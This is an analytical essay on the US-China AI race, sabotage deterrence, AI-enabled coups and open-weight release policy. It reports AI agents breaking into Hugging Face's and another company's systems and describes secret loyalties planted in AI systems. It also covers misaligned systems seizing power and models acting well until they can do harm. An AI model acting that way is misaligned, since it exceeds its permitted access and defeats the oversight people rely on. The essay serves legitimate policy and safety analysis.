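The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. A government that wanted above all to reach AGI first would be unlikely to let its rival buy those chips. The US government seems more concerned with helping its companies prosper, through both light regulation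 and export sales.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found no support in China's public rhetoric, or in what is known about its investment, for the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Kyle Chan, an analyst who gave written testimony to a US House committee, reached a similar view from China's official plans. The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices. Chan says Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy and are not aiming for AGI. He adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. China can therefore be a serious military competitor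 without racing to AGI.

The *Global Times*, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto. The article shows how the proposal can look from China, given that Amodei also wants to cut off China's supply of chips. It is not a statement of government policy, however, and does not establish whether China wants AGI first.

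Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. Also, a government that planned to surprise its rival would not announce its project, though a large project would be hard to hide because it would need huge data centres and a lot of electricity.

The size of the gap is also disputed. In April 2026, Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* reported on a Stanford study, while Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind. The gap in computing power is much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

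Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close to American ones by using smuggled chips, renting computers in other countries and systematically copying American models. Anthropic sells competing models, so it gains from stricter controls. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith and ignoring evidence against them.

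China could be staying close behind the United States without wanting to be first, because following a leader is easier than overtaking one. Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but has not made AGI a national goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that American talk of a race could change this. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is trying to dominate them with AGI, they will have a strong reason to build it themselves.

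### The case for getting there first

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He warns that an authoritarian government could use it to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. If someone is going to have this power, he would prefer it to be a democracy.

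The strongest form of such an advantage is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. If AGI can provide one, a country that comes second could lose its independence. The fear of an authoritarian victory is also reasonable, given the surveillance China already carries out in Xinjiang.

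Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would help with safety too. He thinks the greatest danger comes from a close race, in which each side abandons caution because the other might win. A country that is well ahead could use some months of its lead to work on alignment before it builds anything more powerful. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

Amodei makes a more cautious version of this argument. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 he urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May, Anthropic published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in developing and using AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that in November Amodei called for a slower pace but still rejected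 a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Supporters of racing can also argue that it would bring the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, sooner. They can add that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers learn most about alignment from the most capable models and may need those models to help with their research.

### How much safety can a lead buy?

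Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China keeps its current pace, the United States can therefore pause AI development for at most 6 to 12 months before China catches up.

Even modest precautions would use up a lot of that time. Anthropic's six-week delay is 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month lead. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model. If American companies did nothing else during each wait and China did not wait, a six-month lead would run out after two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits, and a twelve-month lead after four or six.

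Theft could shorten the lead further. If Chinese spies copied a model two months after its developer finished it, the developer's lead on that model would be two months, however far ahead it had been before. Stolen research secrets would help a rival less directly, because the rival would still have to train a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Only level 5 is meant to stop a determined attack by a powerful state, and companies could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

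Racing to gain a lead also reduces the time for safety research before the leader can use that lead. Suppose AGI is four years away at an unhurried pace and two years away in a race. Safety researchers lose two years to the race, and a lead of 6 to 12 months restores at most one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each model before a more capable one replaces it.

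This calculation understates Aschenbrenner's case if China would race anyway, since the unhurried four years would then never have been available. A lead may also be worth more than its length in months, because AI systems may do much of the safety research. If they worked ten times as fast as people, they could do five years of work in six months. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI can speed up everything safety depends on. Legislatures still need time to debate laws, and governments to negotiate with one another.

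China's progress might also slow if the United States paused, because Chinese developers that rely on copying American models would have less to copy. A six-month pause might therefore shrink the American lead by less than six months, though nobody knows how much less.

A country can also widen its lead by slowing its rival, which takes nothing away from its own safety research. Amodei wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, end China's remote access to data centres, and protect models and secrets from theft. He argues that this would give American companies time to be more careful. The plan is better for safety than simply going faster, but it only works if companies use the extra time for safety. China may also see it as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

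Many precautions would hardly affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%, which would still leave an advantage of at least 9.8 times. This estimate does not cover a long pause by one country, but it is a good answer to the objection that ordinary testing and reporting rules would let China win.

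### Would the winner really dominate?

Reaching AGI first would give the United States a decisive advantage only if being slightly ahead is enough, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

Military power also depends on having many weapons, and even if AI designs a drone factory, the factory still has to be built. Research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that countries turn them into military strength slowly. A rival that falls behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

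An intelligence explosion is the most likely way for one country to gain a decisive advantage, because it could open a gap too quickly for any of this to help. But it would also leave less time to make the leading systems safe, so it is also the scenario in which the leading country is most likely to lack the control over its AI that it would need to dominate others.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give whichever state builds it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

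If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. It can respond by stealing the technology or attacking the project. If it steals the technology, the United States gains no lead. Better security can prevent theft, but that makes an attack more tempting, so protecting the lead could make the country less safe.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out of this dilemma, and reject them all:

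- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely, because other countries could notice the construction, the use of electricity, the purchases of equipment and the movements of researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
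- China might believe it could still win, and so prefer racing to attacking. But this requires a close race, with no lead left to spend on safety.

The third point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner. He wants a large lead because a close race is dangerous, but such a lead would give China the strongest reason to attack.

The trap has two further parts. First, a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Such a system would probably have to improve very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and this would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Second, even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overrule everyone else in their country.

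*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by considering three risks: the United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that China would not start a war to stop the United States from winning, and that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

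Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who believe AI will give one side a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to add to military power gradually can reject the argument, because rivals would then have less to fear from each other. But that person also loses the main reason to race, since coming second would no longer be a disaster. A supporter of racing could also reply that governments are less rational than the argument requires. China might see enough of a threat to race but still be unwilling to attack a nuclear power.

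### How a race could lead to war

The most direct route is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking one another because the victim could retaliate. AI might weaken this protection by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by greatly improving missile defences. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have to act before its rival's system was ready.

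It might choose a limited attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres, hoping the other side would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing by starting a war, so this is weak evidence about what real governments would do.

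A war could also start by mistake, because two countries could each believe they were ahead in AI and expect to win. AI capability can't be counted the way satellites count missiles, and the tests for it are imprecise. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it.

AI could also speed up attacks and leave leaders less time to think, so a government may let AI systems recommend or even choose a response. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system, known as the "dead hand", and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want something similar. An AI system in that role could miss things that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy could manipulate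 it.

Taiwan makes the competition over AI more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory. If both governments believed that chips would determine which of them dominated the other, each would have more to lose in a crisis over the island.

There are good reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and many leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, but they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

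The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would end nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon also questions whether people can usefully define something that, by assumption, they cannot yet conceive of.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They also point out that mistaken fears can be dangerous. If a government believes its missiles are vulnerable, it may fire them early in a crisis even if Fearon is right that they would have survived.

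Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, goes further and argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think that AGI could be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that lead to wars. It could also help governments monitor arms control agreements. This might well be true of a reliable system that both sides trusted. But a race makes such a system less likely, because each side would build its own in secret and with less testing.

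### Does a rational state have to race?

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too.

Both papers use made-up numbers for how much each outcome is worth to a state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of both sides racing, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone, because it may not bring a decisive advantage.

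| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers show how much a state would have to trust its rival. In the trust dilemma, if p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races, so holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even a fairly unreliable agreement could give a state that much trust in its rival.

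Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs are much less encouraging than their conclusion. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

They have two answers to this. First, the numbers depend on the rival's choice being fixed, but a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and it can also offer agreements or threaten sanctions. Second, the numbers depend on losing to a rival being worse than a race between both sides. If such a race could easily end in human extinction, its value might be below zero, and then holding back would be better even if the rival raced. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead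 countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Much therefore depends on how bad a government thinks losing would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so on these numbers it should build. But the example leaves out war. If building also carried a separate 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be about 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. The 20% would also fall if the United States could check that China was holding back, and rise if an American project alarmed China.

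### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an alternative to racing. Wang had taken out his advertisement about winning the AI war earlier that year. The paper argues that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every major power can do this, none can expect to finish a bid for superintelligence, so none has much reason to start.

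They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state could begin with covert sabotage, such as damaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists what the plan requires: communication between the rivals, effective sabotage methods, ways for each side to observe the other, and data centres built far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

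The plan is attractive because it does not require governments to trust each other, and it would slow both sides down rather than leave one ahead. The extra time could go into safety research or negotiations.

Critics doubt that states could detect a project in time. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a developer can also make progress through better algorithms, which need no new buildings. AI Frontiers argues that detection is a bigger problem than the plan's supporters acknowledge. The commercial models of 2026 make detection even harder, because companies use them both to serve customers and to help build their successors. A data centre may therefore look the same from outside whether or not it is being used to pursue superintelligence.

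Timing an attack is difficult even with good information. A state that attacks too early may destroy an ordinary commercial data centre and start a conflict for nothing. If it waits for clear evidence, the rival may already have a system that can defend itself. An intelligence explosion would shorten the time between too early and too late. The threat of sabotage would also weaken over the years, because better hardware and algorithms will reduce the need for large data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI down for a while rather than stop it.

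The greatest worry is escalation. If AI makes computer networks much easier to defend, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving only missiles. A state might also fire missiles at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a dangerous model. The threat deters a government only if its leaders know that their rivals fear superintelligence enough to carry it out. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously might provoke an attack without knowing that it risked one.

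Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on measures that make the threats less likely to escalate. This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage is dangerous, because a race without agreed limits could be more dangerous, but it is weaker on the problem of detection, because a state can't deter a project it doesn't know about.

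Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not tell whether the plan or a race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. They think sabotage is most worth considering when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

During the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, China could easily mistake this for the start of a sabotage campaign. The American government might not be able to correct the mistake in time, because the company responsible might not yet know what its agents had done.

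## Would an AGI that obeys its owner be safe?

An obedient AI agent would never break into a foreign data centre against its owner's wishes, but it would if its owner told it to. Alignment can protect people from an AI system while making whoever controls that system far more powerful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that reducing the first danger may therefore increase the second. Their argument has four premises:

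1. AGI will be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably do so, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. An aligned AGI gives this power to the people it obeys, and some of them might use it to dominate everyone else.
4. People cannot carry out a long plan with an AGI that does not share their goals, so misuse on this scale depends on alignment.

The Chinese spying operation of 2025 illustrates the fourth premise on a small scale, because the spies had to check everything Claude told them. They could have skipped the checking with a more reliable model, unless it had also been better at refusing to help them.

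The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, which is closer to superintelligence than to a system that matches capable humans. They think the same trade-off may exist for today's systems, with less severe risks on both sides.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputes the second premise. He argues that extreme power is often no more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, and that trying to seize it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could seize power with few downsides, and that some goals have no natural limit. A system that wants to "have fun tonight" needs little power, but one that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more. Their point about downsides would not apply to a system that people could still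 defeat.

The third premise depends on whose goals the system shares. If it gave proper weight to everyone's interests, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, so they call the problem a trade-off that depends on circumstances rather than an inescapable dilemma. But they point out that someone could retrain such a system to serve a smaller group.

### Do any alignment methods escape the problem?

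A system can share its owner's goals in two ways. With static alignment, it keeps the goals its owner has now, even if the owner's goals change. With dynamic alignment, its goals change along with the owner's. Dynamic alignment lets people correct a mistake, but it also lets a dictator or thief who takes over the system give it new goals. Static alignment makes this harder, but the system may keep pursuing a goal that its owner has come to regret.

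The main training methods have a similar drawback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more useful to a criminal, and only harmlessness works against this. A small amount of inexpensive further training can remove that harmlessness.

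Another method, representation engineering, changes the patterns of activity inside a model and can make it more honest or more deceptive. At present, this requires access to the model's internal workings, whereas anyone who can type a question can attempt a jailbreak. How much a method adds to the risk of misuse therefore depends partly on who can use it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could reduce one danger without increasing the other:

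- Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile requests.
- AI control looks for ways to keep a system safe even if it is misaligned and tries to get around its restrictions.
- Developers could give systems limited goals, or build systems that follow learned rules of thumb instead of making plans.

None of these is a complete answer. A perfectly robust system would resist correction even if its developers had chosen its goals badly. AI control might give the owner more power, because a company that can get useful work out of a misaligned system can also get harmful work out of it. Companies also want agents that plan, because those can do more jobs.

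Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more confidence in measures outside the model, such as independent risk assessments, legal liability, customer identity checks and less competition between developers. These can reduce both dangers. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth having even if it makes misuse somewhat more likely.

### How a small group could seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. In 1973, two senior American officials left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that advanced AI could remove this check on power in three ways.

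The first is open loyalty to one leader. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody has settled which comes first, the robots might follow an illegal order from the head of state. A leader would not need to automate the whole army, because small forces have seized power before. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

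The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to build successors that appear to serve their users but really serve him. Those successors could pass the loyalty on to later models, including some that the army buys. This would be hard today, because people still take part in developing models and could notice. It becomes easier as AI takes over more of that work.

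The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough computing power for around 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. An executive who controlled these copies could use them to plan a political campaign, break into military networks or design weapons, without needing staff who might report it.

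AI could also help an elected leader weaken a democracy gradually. Government offices could use AI systems loyal to the leader to watch opponents and search for laws to prosecute them under. If a government came to rely on taxes from AI companies, it would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Davidson and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil or minerals for revenue, whose governments often become less accountable.

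This warning concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, and nobody has yet staged such a coup. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would attempt one. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues argue that democracies have been safe partly because a coup needs many people to cooperate, so their past record is a poor guide once machines can replace those people.

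### Would safeguards stop a coup?

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI or get around a company's security. They also say that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy it from several independent developers.

Outside auditors would then look for hidden loyalties. They need access to a model's training data as well as its answers. In an experiment the report cites, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model missed it. Companies should also split development between teams and keep digital fingerprints of finished models, so others can detect tampering. These protections have to work against the chief executive too.

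The third group of safeguards prevents one person from having far better AI than everyone else. Companies would share powerful systems with employees, auditors, legislators from all major parties and, where safe, the public. Several government bodies would instead supervise work on military abilities.

A leader who wants power might remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't change a supplier's contract by itself, and that other powerful people would object to losing their access. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists who would not attempt a coup unless they had an easy chance. These are good reasons to think safeguards would help, but they are weaker in a war or other emergency, when leaders can more easily demand exceptions.

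Another difficulty is deciding what an AI system should do when the law is unclear. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to be the lawful government. A system that always obeys its commander could help with a coup, but one that decides for itself might refuse a lawful order, including an order to shut down. The report suggests giving autonomous weapons an off switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. That would help with shutdown, but someone would still have to decide who may use the switch.

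A coup could also lead to a loss of control if the systems that carried it out were secretly misaligned, because they might later take power from the person they had helped. Misuse and misalignment can therefore make each other worse, even if alignment often means trading one risk against the other.

### One project or many?

Some people want to combine frontier AI development in a single national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. The project would have no domestic rivals, so it could spend more time on safety, and it could concentrate its security on fewer sites.

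Davidson and colleagues think that a single AI project would make a coup more likely. Nobody outside it would understand the latest systems well enough to audit them. Without competitors for customers, it would have less reason to share its best models. The government and army would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all the AI systems they used.

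Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. People disagree partly about which danger is greater. Someone who expects careless competition to end in a loss of control has more reason to accept a single project than someone who mainly fears a dictator.

Much also depends on how the project is run. Several companies could adapt and sell its models, and courts and legislators could supervise it, with senior appointments requiring their approval. If the first AGI project might become a world government, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours one led by a coalition of democratic countries under a temporary agreement. Countries outside the coalition would share the benefits and receive credible assurances about their sovereignty. Such a coalition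 would be harder for one leader to take over, but also harder to set up quickly.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed the opposite remedy in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would find and repair the flaws.

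Zuckerberg thinks no single system can be good for everyone, because people want different things. Meta would therefore align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. It would also resume releasing some open-weight models. He argues that openness helps defenders, pointing out that Hugging Face and other companies used open models to repair flaws after recent security incidents.

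Zuckerberg does not want to leave safety entirely to users. Under his proposal, developers would give the government unfinished versions of new models so it could protect important systems before the models are released. Meta's independent directors would approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them. This arrangement is close to the divided authority that Davidson and colleagues recommend, but Zuckerberg controls Meta, which may limit the board's independence.

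His plan would also leave a lot of power with Meta, which would run most people's agents on its own computers and publish only some of its models. If billions of people relied on one company's agents, a hidden loyalty in those agents would be as dangerous as one in a government project. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware depend less on its developer, but the model they downloaded could still have a hidden loyalty.

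### The case against wide release

Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who expects AI to become harder to switch off, told the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to pause advanced AI and favour tools that people can control. He objects to building superintelligence at all, so sharing it more widely would not satisfy him.

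Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think open-weight release is the most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because users can remove a model's safety training. They also see benefits, since independent researchers can study open models and concentrating AI in a few hands creates its own risk of misuse. They are unsure which effect is larger.

The comparison with lawyers works only where defenders can undo or prevent the harm. A court can hear both sides before it decides, and a company can repair a software flaw before anyone exploits it. But if someone releases a new virus, giving everyone else the same AI doesn't cure the people already infected. Zuckerberg replies that attacks of this kind have been rare, and that governments should control dangerous materials and speed up new treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful examples appeared. That could be too late for open-weight models,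 because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

His plan could also weaken protection for models that Meta runs itself, because it includes a private mode in which even the company cannot see what people ask. This mode would protect dissidents from their governments, but Meta could no longer search those conversations for signs of an attack.

On loss of control, the Meta essay argues that widespread use of personal agents would show that developers had solved alignment, because billions of people will adopt agents only if they trust them. Users would notice an agent that often ignored them, but they would be much less likely to notice one that behaved well until it had a rare opportunity to do harm.

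Zuckerberg recognises a harder problem with self-improving AI. He thinks developers will have to let such systems direct substantial computing power or fall behind, and that a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each computer. He would therefore reserve most computing power for people's own goals. But if a system had 10% of the world's computers and used them 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it would have about 92% of the effective computing power. His plan works only if others get similar improvements soon enough.

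### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models are far behind the frontier, releasing them spreads power less, but defenders have more time to prepare for what the models can do. Davidson and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that less well-funded groups could often match a frontier model one to two years later. The computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling by two-thirds each year, so after two years a developer would need only a ninth as much. Davidson and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as a sign that catching up might be getting easier.

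This estimate predates the models of 2026, and it concerns how soon others can copy an ability, not how soon someone will publish it. An overall lag can also hide differences between abilities. An open model might nearly match the best closed one at programming but be much worse at biology, or the reverse.

The lag would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. At that speed, a developer with a one-year lead would be ahead by nine years of progress at the earlier pace. Open-weight models might then do little to stop that developer from dominating everyone else, even if they still helped criminals.

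### The same model in three sets of hands

Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks and do most AI research by itself. It usually obeys its operator, but it may have unintended goals that tests have missed. The table shows how each danger changes if one government, five companies or everyone has the model.

| Who has the model | Misuse | Loss of control | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
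| One government, compared with five companies | Criminal use falls, but the risk of a coup rises | Falls if the government uses the extra time for safety | Falls at home, but may rise abroad |
| Five companies, compared with one government | The risk of a coup falls, but theft and criminal use rise | Rises if they hurry, though they can check one another's systems | Rises |
| Everyone, compared with five companies | Criminal use rises, while the risk of a coup falls if others can keep up | Rises, because nobody can withdraw every faulty copy | Falls for this model, but continues for the next |

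A single government would have fewer copies of the model to guard than several separate holders would. If each holder had an independent 3% chance of losing the model to thieves in a year, five holders would face about a 14% chance of at least one theft. But the officials in charge could use the model against their own citizens, and no outside developer could check it for secret loyalties. A rival country might also see the project as a threat and speed up its own.

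With five companies, an army could buy from several suppliers and use one company's model to look for faults in another's. An executive could still give a model a secret loyalty, but would find it harder to control every system the army used. The companies would also be competing for customers, and any of them might release its model before finishing the tests.

If everyone had the model, no small group could keep its abilities to itself. But if a billion people could run it and one in ten million wanted to use it to cause mass harm, that would be about 100 people. Many of them would lack the skill or materials for a biological attack, but a cyberattack has fewer such obstacles. If the model turned out to be misaligned, its developer could publish a safer version but could not make anyone switch to it.

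Wide release might reduce competition over this model, because a company gains less from being first if others can copy its work, but it would not end the race to build the next one. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Rendall and colleagues quote his essay as an example of American talk about an AI race.

A government or company that keeps a model private can publish it later, but nobody can take back an open-weight release. This is a good reason to delay publication when the danger is unclear. But a coup might be just as permanent, since its leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Delay is therefore much safer if the people who hold the model have to answer to others.

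## What could slow the race, and would it hold?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter about AI that builds better AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, according to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an article by Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

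A proposal can make it easier for a company to hold back by reducing the reward for finishing first, raising the penalty for carelessness, letting companies see what their competitors are doing, or helping them make promises that are hard to break. A voluntary delay like Anthropic's does none of these, because the company's rivals can carry on.

### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies let in outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. On 30 November, he added five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

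1. Companies assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when their own staff start using it, as well as before they release it. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Officials can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
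3. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, check that a company follows its own safety practices.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can stop the training or use of a model that passes a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

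The powers to block a model would raise the penalty for neglecting safety, because a company that rushed to finish a product could lose it. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new law. States could still pass stricter laws.

Amodei would rather limit capability than computing power. A capability limit would cover progress that comes from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But he leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency, so nobody can yet tell how strict the law would be.

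### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent AI from recursively improving itself without any human involvement. He thinks current AI can't do this but may soon be able to. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

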